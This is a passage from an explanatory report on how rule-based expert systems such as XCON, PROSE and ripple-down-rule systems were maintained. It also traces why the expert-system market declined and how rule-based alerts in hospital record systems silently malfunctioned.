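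NEOMYCIN still left out some reasons. Clancey concentrated on strategy and on how diseases were classified, because medical justifications could go into endless detail. The reasons behind the metarules were also unstated. A teaching program would need the reasons for their order, just as GUIDON had needed the reasons for the order of conditions in MYCIN's rules.

Making everything explicit did not always make the program easier to understand. Clancey and Conrad Bock rewrote the part that carried out the strategy as logical rules, but the new version ran about ten times slower and was too obscure to read or maintain, so they went back to the original.

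### Recording how a program was designed

William Swartout took a different approach in XPLAIN, a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. An automatic programmer wrote the code for the dosing steps by combining medical facts and general methods that the developers had entered.

High blood calcium and the drug digitalis can both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely. XPLAIN had a general method for reducing a drug's dose if the patient had a condition that made the drug more dangerous. Its automatic programmer used this fact and method to derive a step that checked the patient's calcium and lowered the dose if necessary. The programmer also recorded how it had derived the step, so XPLAIN could explain why the check made sense as well as report that it had made one.

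Swartout worked with Robert Neches and Johanna Moore at the University of Southern California on the Explainable Expert Systems project, which developed this idea with maintenance in mind. Its knowledge base also included definitions of terms and trade-offs between methods, and the system kept a history of the design decisions behind the finished program. A maintainer could change a fact or method and have the system derive the affected steps again, instead of searching the code for everything that depended on it. If MYCIN's team had worked this way, they could have linked the rule about tetracycline to the harm it was meant to prevent.

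The project demonstrated the idea on research programs, so it's unclear how much work the approach would have saved on a system as large as XCON. The approach also demanded more from experts than writing rules did, because they had to supply the reasons for a rule before the automatic programmer could derive it. Clancey found that physicians often couldn't explain why rules they believed and followed were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively.

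A simpler option was to record whatever reasons people could give. Rules in MYCIN could have text entries labelled JUSTIFICATION and AUTHOR, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's concluding chapter. MYCIN could not reason with these notes, but a maintainer could read them and find out whom to ask.

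## Which redesigns made large rule bases easier to maintain?

A maintainer could learn why a rule existed from text notes like MYCIN's, but the notes did not limit what a change to the rule might affect. Several groups redesigned the knowledge base to limit those effects. DEC sorted XCON's rules by the job they did, AT&T replaced rules with descriptions of its products, and Paul Compton's group stored each correction as an exception to an existing rule. Other researchers left the rules as they were and wrote programs to search them for mistakes. Compton's method has the best record in practice, though mostly on tasks simpler than configuring a computer.

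### Sorting XCON's rules by job

DEC developed the language RIME for XCON's successor because maintainers often couldn't tell what a rule was for. As Menzies describes it, RIME treated the work as a series of choices between possible actions, with rules to guide those choices. Its editor wrote even complex rules from the maintainer's answers to a few questions.

DEC also divided the rules into modules. According to Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, who built a configurator for AT&T, DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, and modules let each maintainer specialise (*A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, 1993).

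The earlier disk cabinet example shows what can change when rules are sorted by job. Removable disks had to go in the top space, and a new fixed disk, the model X, overheated in the bottom space. The table sketches an invented program, not RIME code, that repeats these jobs in order until every disk has a place.

| Job | Rule |
|---|---|
| Propose | Any waiting disk may go in any free space |
| Reject | A removable disk may not go in a bottom space |
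| Choose | Prefer a bottom space to a top one |
| Act | Put the disk in the chosen space and mark the space as used |
| Recover | If a disk is waiting and no proposal is left, add a cabinet |

To introduce the model X, a maintainer adds one rule to the "reject" group that prohibits placing a model X in a bottom space. If a customer orders a model X and a removable disk, the program puts one of them in the top space, finds no permitted place for the other and adds a second cabinet. In the original version, the maintainer had to write two new rules and change an old one.

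The comparison slightly overstates the new version's advantage, because that version included a rule for adding a cabinet from the start. The larger gain is that the maintainer no longer has to work out which rule will fire first. The preference for bottom spaces is control knowledge, and it now has its own group. In XCON's rule for RL02 disks, such knowledge was mixed in with the technical conditions and looked just like them.

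Soloway, Bachant and Jensen assessed in 1987 whether RIME would make XCON easier to maintain. DEC was still writing the new version, so they could evaluate only its potential. The best test would have been to compare hours per change, or the share of changes that broke something, before and after the rewrite, but nobody seems to have published such figures.

The later evidence is indirect. The 1988 rule count in the University of Auckland notes shows that XCON was still growing, but not whether RIME made it easier to extend. Wright and colleagues wrote in 1993 that DEC had developed its new techniques to make maintenance easier and more cost-effective, which describes DEC's aim rather than the result. The Middlesex University note describes XCON's rewriting as expensive but gives no cost figure.

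When Bachant (1988) wrote *RIME*, XCON was about ten years old and she had worked on it for years. She said DEC understood XCON's task well enough for the program to run every day and perform well, but still not well enough to design a tool for collecting its knowledge. She presented the RIME language only as groundwork for such a tool.

SALT, a tool of this kind, used a fixed method that proposed a solution and then revised it, and it collected from experts only the knowledge that this method needed. Menzies reports that SALT itself generated 2,130 of its 3,062 rules, or about 70 per cent. Because the method was fixed, SALT's developers could not easily adapt it to tasks that needed a different one. RIME's method was more general, and Menzies thought it debatable whether RIME had the same weakness.

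He also doubted that the chosen method would stay fixed. The research literature contained at least eight definitions of "diagnosis", and a maintainer who preferred a different one from the original author's might want to rewrite much of the system.

Yen, Juang and MacGregor's own language, CLASP, dealt more directly with the order in which rules fired. OPS5 ranked rules by counting their tests, which is why the rule for the model X displaced the ordinary rule. CLASP treated one method as more specific than a second only if the second applied in every situation where the first did. By that definition the rule for the model X would not have taken priority, because it could apply when the bottom space was full and the ordinary rule could not. Programmers could also specify how to choose among methods for each operation, for example to display every warning about a car instead of just one. But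 Yen and colleagues argued for these benefits with a simple example and did not measure them on a large system.

### Describing the product instead of the procedure

AT&T Network Systems sold telephone equipment with so many options that its ordering information was hard to keep current. The official version was in engineering drawings, which many employees couldn't read. Staff reworked it into paper guides, spreadsheets and small programs, which often went out of date. A team of seven built a configurator called PROSE to replace them, and it processed its first order in August 1990. Some of the products it covered changed nearly as fast as DEC's 40 to 50 per cent a year.

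PROSE's knowledge base consists of declarative descriptions, which state what a valid product is like without any instructions about what to do when. Wright and colleagues print the description of one shelf in a machine that routes telephone signals. The shelf has seven slots, which hold circuit packs for the lines and packs that monitor the signals. Two of the statements about it are, in plain words:

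- The number of line packs is at most 7 minus the number of monitoring packs.
- The number of line packs equals the number of lines divided by 28, minus the number of "common" packs, which supply power and connections.

Suppose a customer wants 224 lines, the most the shelf can carry, with one common pack. The shelf then needs 224 ÷ 28 − 1 = 7 line packs. If the customer also wants two monitoring packs, only 7 − 2 = 5 line packs will fit. PROSE reports the conflict and lets the user decide what to give up. Reducing the order to 168 lines would resolve it, because 168 lines need only 168 ÷ 28 − 1 = 5 line packs.

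The two statements can be read in any order, and PROSE used the same statements to produce configurations and to check those that customers had drawn up. Separate, conventional code controlled what to try first. To prepare a price quote, for instance, this code looked for solutions that needed one frame of equipment, then two, and so on, and stopped at the smallest number that worked.

This separation made at least two later changes easier. Soon after the first release, AT&T made sweeping changes to the machine, and the team added them to the product descriptions without changing the search code. Sales staff, engineers and customer service all got the new version at once, because their programs used the same descriptions. Later, when some customers wanted to see only certain classes of configuration, the team made a small change to the search code and didn't have to change the descriptions.

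PROSE's language, C-Classic, also checked the descriptions against each other whenever someone loaded the knowledge base. If a maintainer defined a special version of the shelf with eight line packs, this would contradict the limit of seven inherited from the general description, and the maintainer would find out before anyone placed an order. Wright and colleagues thought these checks let them make frequent changes with confidence. But the checks could miss a false statement if it didn't contradict another description. If the maintainer typed 6 instead of 7 as the limit, the descriptions would still be consistent, but PROSE would start rejecting some valid orders.

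C-Classic's designers kept the language simple partly so that the checks would stay fast. The language had no general way to express "or" or "not". AT&T's team managed with a few hand-written functions, but GARVAN-ES1's rule about thyroxine doses, with its three alternatives and its exclusion of screening cases, would have been awkward to write. Product experts could follow the descriptions with a little help but could not yet update them on their own. For this machine, the knowledge base made up only 15 per cent of PROSE's code, and the rest was ordinary software that needed ordinary maintenance.

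The evidence for PROSE comes from its developers, after less than three years of use. They list lower costs and faster updates as expected benefits, not results. Specifications had taken 7 to 14 days to reach the factory, and PROSE could send a valid order immediately, but that shows the value of having a configurator, not how easy PROSE was to maintain. The two changes described above are better evidence, though the team might have chosen to report them because they went well.

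Other companies moved in the same direction. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, a set of lecture slides, traces configurators from rule-based expert systems to models that keep product knowledge separate from problem-solving knowledge. This suggests that professional configurator developers found the separation worthwhile.

### Storing corrections as exceptions

Compton's group started from the assumption that experts' rules would always turn out to be too general. Instead of trying to get each rule right, they designed ripple-down rules to make corrections quick and safe. The simplest version works like this:

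1. The program starts with a rule that applies to every case.
2. When a rule's conditions hold, the program notes its conclusion and tries that rule's exceptions in order, until it finds one whose conditions also hold.
3. It then tries the exceptions to that exception, and so on. The last rule whose conditions held gives the answer.
4. If an expert rejects the answer, the program compares the new case with the case stored with the rule responsible, and lists the differences.
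5. The expert picks one or more of these differences as the conditions of a new rule. The program adds it after the existing exceptions to the faulty rule and stores the new case with it.

The following example is invented but uses comments like those in the thyroid rules. At first the program has only Rule 0, which makes no comment on any patient. The case stored with that rule is a healthy person's. Three patients then arrive, all with low thyroxine and normal TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid.

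| Patient | Program's comment | Correct comment | Differences listed | Expert picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who is ill | None | Effect of the illness | From the healthy person: low thyroxine; ill | Low thyroxine |
| B, who takes thyroxine | Effect of the illness | The dose is too low | From A: not ill; takes thyroxine | Takes thyroxine |
| C, who has had thyroid surgery | Effect of the illness | Consistent with surgery | From A: not ill; has had surgery | Has had surgery |

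After these three corrections, the rules form a small tree:

- Rule 0: For every patient, make no comment. (Stored case: the healthy person)
  - Rule 1, an exception to Rule 0: If thyroxine is low, comment "Effect of the illness". (Stored case: A)
    - Rule 2, an exception to Rule 1: If the patient takes thyroxine, comment "The dose is too low". (Stored case: B)
    - Rule 3, an exception to Rule 1, tried if Rule 2 doesn't apply: If the patient has had thyroid surgery, comment "Consistent with surgery". (Stored case: C)

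Rule 1 is bad because the expert who wrote it forgot to mention that A was ill, but nobody ever has to rewrite it. The expert only has to say how B differs from A.

The stored cases prevent a correction from undoing earlier ones. When the expert corrects B's comment, the program doesn't offer "normal TSH" as a condition, because A also has normal TSH and a rule with only that condition would change A's comment too. Rule 3 can't change B's comment either, since Rule 2 applies to B and the program never reaches Rule 3.

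The protection covers only stored cases. For a patient who takes thyroxine and is also seriously ill, the right comment might be "Effect of the illness". Rule 2 would change it to "The dose is too low", and no stored case would reveal the mistake. Compton, Preston and colleagues acknowledge in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* (1996) that the method provides no "total validation".

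Ripple-down rules also avoid most of the interactions that made XCON hard to change. The program goes through the tree once, and no rule changes the facts of the case, so one rule can't use up a space that another needs. A new rule affects only the cases that used to get their answer from the rule it corrects.

A later version can give several independent conclusions for one case. Any stored case might then satisfy a new rule, so the program shows the expert the ones that do, one at a time, until the rule excludes them all. Experts usually wrote a precise enough rule after seeing two or three.

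### Ripple-down rules in use

PEIRS, the first large test of ripple-down rules, commented on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A doctor there, rather than a knowledge engineer, added its rules. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, reports that PEIRS ended up with about 2,000 rules. Menzies reports that adding them took a few minutes a day, and that PEIRS covered about a fifth of human biochemistry with 99 per cent accuracy.

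The 99 per cent accuracy figure may overstate how often the comments were right. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and only about 100 of them received comments. If the figure covers all 500, there were about five errors a day, and if all five were among the comments, only 95 per cent of the comments were right. A pathologist checked the comments before they went out.

PEIRS went out of use because the hospital installed a new information system that could not send it cases or receive its comments, not because its rules had become unmanageable. MYCIN and QMR had also connected poorly to hospital computers, a problem that better rules or profiles would not have fixed.

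Members of the PEIRS group then founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, to sell the method to laboratories. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) describes one laboratory that added over 16,000 rules in 29 months and interpreted six million cases. That is about 26 new rules every working day, roughly twice as many as XCON's maintainers changed a day, but only one new rule for every 375 cases.

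Adding a rule with the company's software typically takes a pathologist a minute or two, not counting the time spent reading reports and noticing errors. It is fast partly because the pathologist has already seen what is wrong with the comment. The time does not seem to rise as a knowledge base grows, which is the important difference from XCON. In one knowledge base that reached 3,000 rules over eight years, pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. That is at most just under 100 hours in total, or about two minutes a rule.

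By the time of the appendix, more than 90 sites used the company's technology. They had over 800 knowledge bases, the largest with about 16,000 rules. Many of these figures come from the company, in which Compton holds a few shares, and they don't show how often the comments are right. But laboratories have kept paying for the software and adding rules for years, which they probably wouldn't have done if maintenance had become a burden.

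### What does the method cost?

The main drawback of ripple-down rules is that they duplicate knowledge. In the example, the exception for patients who take thyroxine is attached only to Rule 1. If an expert later adds a rule about low T3 elsewhere in the tree, that rule will also be wrong for these patients until someone notices and adds the exception again. If the laboratory then changes its advice on thyroxine doses, someone must find every copy.

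Database designers try to avoid this problem by storing each fact only once, and Menzies describes a proposal by Debenham to organise knowledge bases in the same way. Compton and colleagues accept that broader, shared rules would need fewer entries, but they decided that the difficulty of maintaining such rules outweighed this advantage.

They had also tested how much the trees grow. In simulations, trees built by correcting errors in random order were at least as compact and accurate as rules that a machine-learning program derived from the data. The "expert" in these simulations was itself a program whose knowledge came from machine learning, so the tests don't show how the trees would compare with a knowledge base that a careful person had organised.

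The laboratory with 16,000 rules was probably right to accept duplication. Even if half of the rules were duplicates and each took two minutes, the waste would have been about 270 hours over 29 months, or nine hours a month. Working out which general rule would cover all the copies, and what else it would affect, could easily have taken longer. Duplication would be harder to justify in a subject where one change makes hundreds of rules wrong at once, as a new family of computers could at DEC.

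IBM's version for cleaning up Indian street addresses kept some of the shared knowledge in dictionaries, so maintainers could correct some errors by updating a dictionary instead of adding a rule. PEIRS-style trees gave maintainers no similar help with basic terms. One medical system, for example, tested whether TSH was "high", but the definition of "high" was in separate code that the method didn't help maintain.

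Configuration is harder for ripple-down rules than commenting on blood tests, because each part of the answer can depend on the others. The program has to go through its rules repeatedly, adding to the case as it goes, which brings back the interactions between rules that a single pass avoids. Kang proposed also storing partly completed cases to guard each step, but this was still an experiment in 1996. When Mulholland and colleagues used the method to configure laboratory equipment for separating ions, they needed an extra layer to control several trees and could not maintain that layer with ripple-down rules.

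The method also corrects errors only after someone has noticed them. To make errors easier to notice, Compton and colleagues had the program record the range of values for each measurement among cases that followed the same path through the rules. It warned the user when a new case fell outside that range. They give the possibly apocryphal example of an expert system that diagnosed pregnancy in a man. This technique would have produced a warning if all the earlier patients on that path had been women.

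In a first trial, the researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. The program warned about every case it got wrong, but it also gave unnecessary warnings on about 40 per cent of cases. In larger simulated tests, the warnings caught many errors but not all. The program checks each measurement separately, so it misses an unusual combination of ordinary values.

### Searching for faulty rules automatically

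Automatic checkers read a rule base without running it and look for patterns that often indicate a mistake. Two rules may give contradictory conclusions from the same facts. A rule may be redundant because a more general one already gives its conclusion, or unreachable because nothing can make its conditions true. Checkers can also look for circular reasoning and combinations of facts that no rule covers. In the thyroid rule file, a checker could have found the rule that appears twice and the alternative that another one already covers.

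These patterns are not always mistakes. A rule that keeps asking the user for a number until it gets a valid one is circular on purpose. For this reason Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, who classified the patterns, called them "anomalies" and not errors. Menzies reproduces results for several expert systems in use, including two called TAPES and DISPLAN:

| Type of anomaly | Real errors in TAPES | Real errors in DISPLAN |
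|---|---|---|
| Redundant rules | 5 of 5 | 4 of 9 |
| Missing rules | 16 of 16 | 17 of 59 |
| Circular reasoning | None found | 20 of 24 |

Every anomaly in TAPES was a real error, but only 41 of 92 were in DISPLAN, the larger system, so someone who knew the subject had to examine each anomaly. That is still a good result for a program that needs no test cases, since finding those 41 errors by reading the rules would have taken much longer.

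Searching for missing rules has limited value. The Garvan thyroid data describe each patient with 32 attributes. Even if each attribute had only two possible values, there would be more than four billion combinations, and Compton and colleagues' set contained 21,822 cases. Most combinations may never occur in a real patient. Experts also tend to speculate about unfamiliar combinations, so filling every gap could add many doubtful rules.

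A checker can't detect a rule that is false but consistent with the others. It would accept MYCIN's rule about tetracycline whether its age limit was seven or eight. It would also miss the fault in the disk example, where the rule for the model X took the only space that the removable disk could use, because none of the rules was contradictory, redundant or unreachable.

Even a very short description can hide such an error. Menzies gives a formula for how fast a population of size N grows:

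rN(1 − N/C)

Here C is the largest population that the environment can support, and r is positive in good conditions and negative in hostile ones. The formula wrongly predicts growth when conditions are hostile and the population exceeds C. For example, if r = −0.1 and 200 animals live where only 100 can survive, it gives −0.1 × 200 × (1 − 2) = 20. Menzies found that many people don't spot this error, and the formula does look reasonable, since growth slows as N approaches C.

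He also cites a 1977 experiment by Myers in which 59 experienced data-processing professionals looked for errors in a 63-line program. They had unlimited time and found, on average, 5 of the 15 errors. These results count against the idea that people can spot errors in knowledge as long as it is readable, an idea that makes languages like C-Classic attractive.

Testing against outside evidence can find errors of this kind. HT4, a program Menzies worked on, checked whether a theory could explain a set of observations. He and others applied it to published theories about how nerves and glands interact, and found errors that nobody had noticed. They found them using the same data that the researchers had published to support their theories.

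Some programs generate test cases for a rule base by working out which inputs would exercise every part of it. An expert must then give the right answer for each case. Menzies points out that if the expert relies on the same mistaken belief that went into the rules, the rules will pass the test.

### Maintaining the maintenance knowledge

The expert's mistaken test answers are another example of the recursive maintenance problem, which also affected QMR's stored cases. If maintainers write a second knowledge base to check the first, they may need a third to check the second. RIME's editor relied on assumptions about how to configure computers, and a change in DEC's methods could have left it with the wrong questions.

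Menzies divided knowledge maintenance into 35 combinations of a type of knowledge and an activity, such as finding faults in rules or repairing definitions. He found no research on more than a third of them and attributed all of these gaps to the recursive problem. For example, researchers had built tools to judge the quality of a knowledge base, but he knew of no work on finding faults in the standards those tools applied.

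The problem is manageable if each layer of knowledge is smaller or less subjective than the one it helps to maintain. Menzies thought only ripple-down rules met this condition. The only knowledge they use for repairs is a short procedure that lists the differences between two cases, and a person can test it by hand.

This is true of the procedure but not of the stored cases, each of which includes an expert's opinion about the right comment. If medical advice changes and patients like B should now get a different comment, the expert will try to correct the program when the next such patient arrives. But B's stored case will block any rule that would also change B's comment, so the expert must first realise that the stored comment is out of date and revise it.

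## How common were maintenance failures, and do they still occur?

The expert systems described so far are well known because people kept them running or studied them for years, and wrote about the work. Little record survives of most others, so we can't judge from XCON and PEIRS how often maintenance failed. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, made the best attempt of the period to find out what happened to a whole group of expert systems.

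### The first commercial systems, five years on

Gill studied the first wave of commercial expert systems, built in the early and mid-1980s. A telephone survey gathered details on an important subset of the systems in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving. Losing two-thirds in five years means losing roughly a fifth of the remaining systems each year. That rate is hard to judge without a similar figure for ordinary business software of the 1980s, which companies also replaced from time to time.

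The causes are more informative than the total. Gill concluded that the systems' short lives were not due to poor technical performance or a failure to meet economic objectives. The main reasons were managerial:

- users did not accept the system;
- the company could not keep the people who had developed it;
- the move from development to maintenance went badly;
- the organisation's priorities changed.

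Even a system that is easy to maintain can fall out of use if users are reluctant or priorities change. The share that fell out of use because of maintenance problems was therefore smaller than two-thirds, perhaps much smaller.

Losing the developers and mishandling the handover are maintenance failures, but they may not be purely managerial ones. A developer's departure ends a system only if nobody else can take over the rules. Even DEC needed about a year of Carnegie Mellon's help to take over XCON, and few companies had a university to help them. If a company's only knowledge engineer left and nobody else could understand the rules, a manager answering a telephone survey might well have described this as a staffing problem. Gill's categories can't distinguish that company from one that didn't bother to hire a replacement.

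### Which systems got counted

Even Gill's sample consisted of systems that someone had chosen to list in a catalogue. Other counts have the same weakness. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 expert systems in use, all from publications. People seldom publish articles about programs their company dropped, so such a count can show what successful systems did but not how many failed.

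Many expert systems never appeared in print. According to *Advanced Information Systems*, an overview of the field, an accurate count had become impossible, partly because companies considered many of theirs highly proprietary. Market figures were no more reliable. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a newsletter's annual review, relied largely on what vendors reported about their own sales and customers, and its editor admitted to "a less than scientific methodology".

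The famous cases are probably unrepresentative in two ways. XCON was much larger than most expert systems. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, who surveyed British business under a government research programme, found that the projects in operation were "relatively simple in form and scope". A small rule base has far fewer possible interactions between rules, so XCON's history likely exaggerates how often rules became too tangled for people to follow. But DEC had more money and more reason to keep its system going than most owners, so XCON also makes expert systems look more durable than they were.

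Surveys of abandoned systems miss some that were never built because people feared the maintenance. Bench-Capon and Coenen thought that upkeep was the greatest barrier to the routine use of expert systems for law, greater than the difficulty of building them. Investors have to estimate how long a system will last, which they can't do without knowing whether it can keep up with the law. Their example was a system for handling injury claims by British Coal employees, which would have needed up to 100 changes a year because of court judgments, new regulations, company policy and other developments.

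### Why the boom ended

The market for expert systems collapsed in the same years. Gill notes that a market predicted to be worth $4 billion turned out to be about a tenth of that size. Historians and people in the industry have offered several explanations, which apply to different groups of people.

The historian Thomas Haigh emphasizes maintenance in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), a column in *Communications of the ACM*. Companies that had bought software to automate expertise found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems. Few companies could sustain that, especially since a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

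DEC could easily afford the maintenance, since it claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But if a company's one expert system saved $200,000 a year, two specialists at $100,000 each would have used up the whole saving.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which came to market at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas that many people doubted, and startups with close ties to universities sold both. Database companies thrived, and the best known, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses. In Haigh's view, the difference was that most buyers of expert-system software struggled to develop the skills to use it.

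Cheaper general-purpose computers hurt the companies that sold specialised ones. MIT alone had produced two firms selling expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. An industry review from the period by Johnson, Hewett and colleagues described a decline in such workstations and in high-priced software toolkits, followed by a "second wave" of real applications on the computers that businesses already used. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins likewise found that British companies mostly used software for personal computers. The shift to cheaper computers explains why many vendors failed, but not why a company would abandon a system that worked, since cheaper machines should, if anything, have made expert systems easier to keep.

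Inflated expectations mattered most to governments and investors. In 1983 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a large programme on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. A year later Drew McDermott of Yale warned that excessive hopes would "eventually result in disaster". He imagined the government programmes collapsing, startups failing and large companies losing interest within five years. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up its self-driving land vehicle project, and its leaders moved on to high-performance computing. Haigh thinks events by the end of the decade closely followed McDermott's scenario.

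Only the explanation about upkeep has much to do with maintenance, and it fits Gill's survey fairly well. When specialists are scarce and wages are rising, developers leave, and the people who inherit their rules are often not trained for the job. Haigh says few companies could sustain the cost, whereas Gill found that missed economic objectives were not the main problem. Both could be right, since a system can be worth more than it costs and still lose the only people who can maintain it.

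The collapse of the market was also partly a change of name. In a later column, *Between the Booms*, Haigh describes how development groups inside companies dropped the label "AI", though some continued their work. In the 1980s people used "expert system" for almost any program that applied stored rules to a complex process. In the 1990s they called the same basic idea "business logic", and rules also became central to network security.

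### Rules in hospital records

Hospitals still use rules on a large scale, under the name clinical decision support. The rules run inside the electronic record system and take their facts from the patient's record, so doctors don't have to type them in, as MYCIN required. When a record meets a rule's conditions, the system displays an alert, such as a reminder to order a test.

Expert systems need a good deal of maintenance. *Evolution of a knowledge base for a clinical decision support system* (Jenders, Huang and colleagues, 1998) examined 156 rule modules that Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center in New York had developed over six and a half years and used in practice. The modules had gone through 2,020 versions, or about 13 each, with 5,528 changed statements. About 39 per cent of the changes were to the medical logic, and 27 per cent were to the parts that fetch data from patient records,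 which tie a rule to codes and databases that other people maintain.

Adam Wright, a medical informatics researcher (not the Wright who built AT&T's configurator), found out by accident what can happen when such a tie breaks. In February 2013 he was demonstrating the record system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and chose an alert about amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat. Amiodarone often disturbs the thyroid, so the alert was meant to suggest a TSH test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year but had not had the test in the past year. Several test patients met these conditions, but the alert did not appear.

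*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traced the fault to November 2009, when someone changed the system's internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the rule, which still looked for 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but their alerts were not due until they had taken amiodarone for a year, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as existing patients stopped the drug and new ones started it. Over more than three years, the alert fired about 23,500 times instead of an expected 33,300. The hospital corrected the rule the day after the demonstration.

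### 850 days without a reminder

After this discovery, the team plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired and looked for odd patterns. The graph for a lead-test alert stood out at once. Massachusetts requires regular lead tests for children, and this alert reminded doctors to order one for two-year-olds who had no result from the past six months. It had abruptly slowed and then stopped in 2009, then abruptly started again in 2011. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four had worked throughout, so doctors would have gone on seeing reminders about lead.

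The hospital's knowledge engineers were supposed to record every edit to a rule, with the reason, in a separate database. That database had no record of changes to this rule since 2006. The codes for lead tests and ages had not changed. While reading the system's source code, the investigators found a little-known log that recorded edits automatically. It showed several changes to the rule around the times when the alert stopped and restarted, but the investigators could not work out their order or exact dates because of a fault in the logging software.

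The team finally had old backup tapes restored and compared the rule before and after it failed. Somebody had added two conditions, one about the child's sex and one about smoking. Each condition needed to specify which values counted, such as "current smoker", but whoever added them had left both blank. The system treated a blank condition as false, so the rule could never fire.

Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer meant to edit another rule and opened this one by mistake. Testing would have covered only the rule the engineer intended to change, because the hospital had no regression tests for the others. Someone later removed the two conditions, again without recording it. That person may have noticed the fault or just been tidying up.

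The alert did not work for 850 days, and the team estimated that about 177,000 reminders failed to appear. Far fewer children were affected, because the same reminder could appear each time another staff member opened a child's record. Some doctors presumably ordered the test anyway.

Nobody had a reason to open this rule, because when a reminder is missing, the child appears not to need one. Anyone who opened it could have seen that it checked whether a two-year-old smoked. Neither the size of the rule base nor unreadable rules explain the failure.

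### Who notices a broken alert?

The same study describes two malfunctions that produced too many alerts, and people noticed both quickly:

| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | 9,774 alerts missing | More than three years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two blank conditions | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days |
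| Aspirin or similar drugs for heart disease | An outside service stopped recognising these drugs | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days |
| Many alerts at once | A software upgrade changed how the system handled variables | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days |

During the last of these, suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests filled the record of a healthy two-month-old boy. Users reported the problem immediately. They also reported the unnecessary aspirin alerts almost at once, but finding the cause of those alerts took several weeks.

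Both faults came from attempts to make the system easier to maintain. The upgrade included a code clean-up for that purpose. The aspirin rule referred to a whole class of drugs so that nobody would have to update a list for each new one, but this made the rule depend on the service that defined the class. When that service failed after a restart, it reported that no drug belonged to the class, and the alert fired for every patient with coronary artery disease.

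To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of such systems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction and 19 had them at least once a year. The most common causes were upgrades to the record system and changes to codes or data fields, each mentioned by 18 respondents. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, and only nine from ongoing testing. None was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users.

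The respondents came from a professional mailing list, and people who had experienced problems may have been more likely to answer, so the survey can't give a reliable rate. It could also miss malfunctions that hospitals never noticed.

A larger study collected 68 malfunctions from 14 sites across the United States. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, held 92 interviews at five organisations, invited reports online and searched alert logs. They sorted the cases by cause:

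| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Mistake in building a correctly designed rule | 14 |
| Mistake in the rule's design | 11 |
| New code or term, with no update to the rule | 10 |
| Defect in the record system's software | 10 |
| Error in moving rules between computer systems, such as from testing to live use | 7 |
| Change in the values a rule expected, such as pounds to kilograms | 6 |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 |
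| Mismatch between the alert's text and its logic | 3 |
| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 |
| Change to a component that another rule also used | 1 |

The last cause is the closest to XCON's problem, and it accounted for only one of the 68 cases. A knowledge engineer corrected a shared list of codes for heart disease to repair one rule, without knowing that another rule used it. Most of these alerts only read the record and display a message, so they have few ways to interfere with each other. In 37 cases, more than half, the trouble came from codes, software or services around the rules, so checking the rules against each other would not have found it.

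Maintenance also still depended on particular people. At one site, a staff member had to switch on the flu vaccination reminder each year. In two separate years that person was on leave, and the reminder never appeared.

Users discovered 37 of the 68 malfunctions. Alerts fired when they shouldn't have in 33 cases and failed to fire in only 18. Silent failures may be much more common than they are in this sample, because many of the cases came from people describing faults they already knew about.

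These figures don't measure how many patients were harmed. The 2017 study had too little information to classify cases by their clinical effects. A legal article, *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, reports that people have attributed serious clinical lapses to decision-support systems and that some of these lapses harmed patients.

### Searching the logs

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, searched the records of every alert at Oregon Health and Science University for silent failures. The Boston hospital had written its own record system, but Oregon used a widely sold commercial product. An expert inspected five years of graphs for 226 alerts and picked out 21 with suspicious changes. Eight were harmless, four were malfunctions, and the team could not explain the other nine. Neither users nor analysts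 had noticed any of the four malfunctions.

In three of the four, the alert had stopped or almost stopped:

- A reminder to give flu vaccine before discharge was missing for two whole seasons, because nobody had switched it back on.
- A reminder to record the height of cancer patients, which doctors need for calculating doses, fell silent when the hospital closed the department named in the rule.
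- An alert about ordering the blood thinner enoxaparin worked only if doctors picked a dummy entry in the drug list. A routine update put the real entry in its place, and the alert dropped from between 60 and 100 a month to fewer than ten.

In the fourth case, which is small and recent, a change had an effect nobody could predict. An alert appeared when a patient with coronary artery disease had no prescription for a suitable drug. In October 2010 someone added more drugs to the list that would satisfy the rule, which should have made the alert rarer. Instead it fired at least twice as often from that day. The rate later dropped to just below its old level. The pharmacy specialists involved could not explain the rise or the drop.

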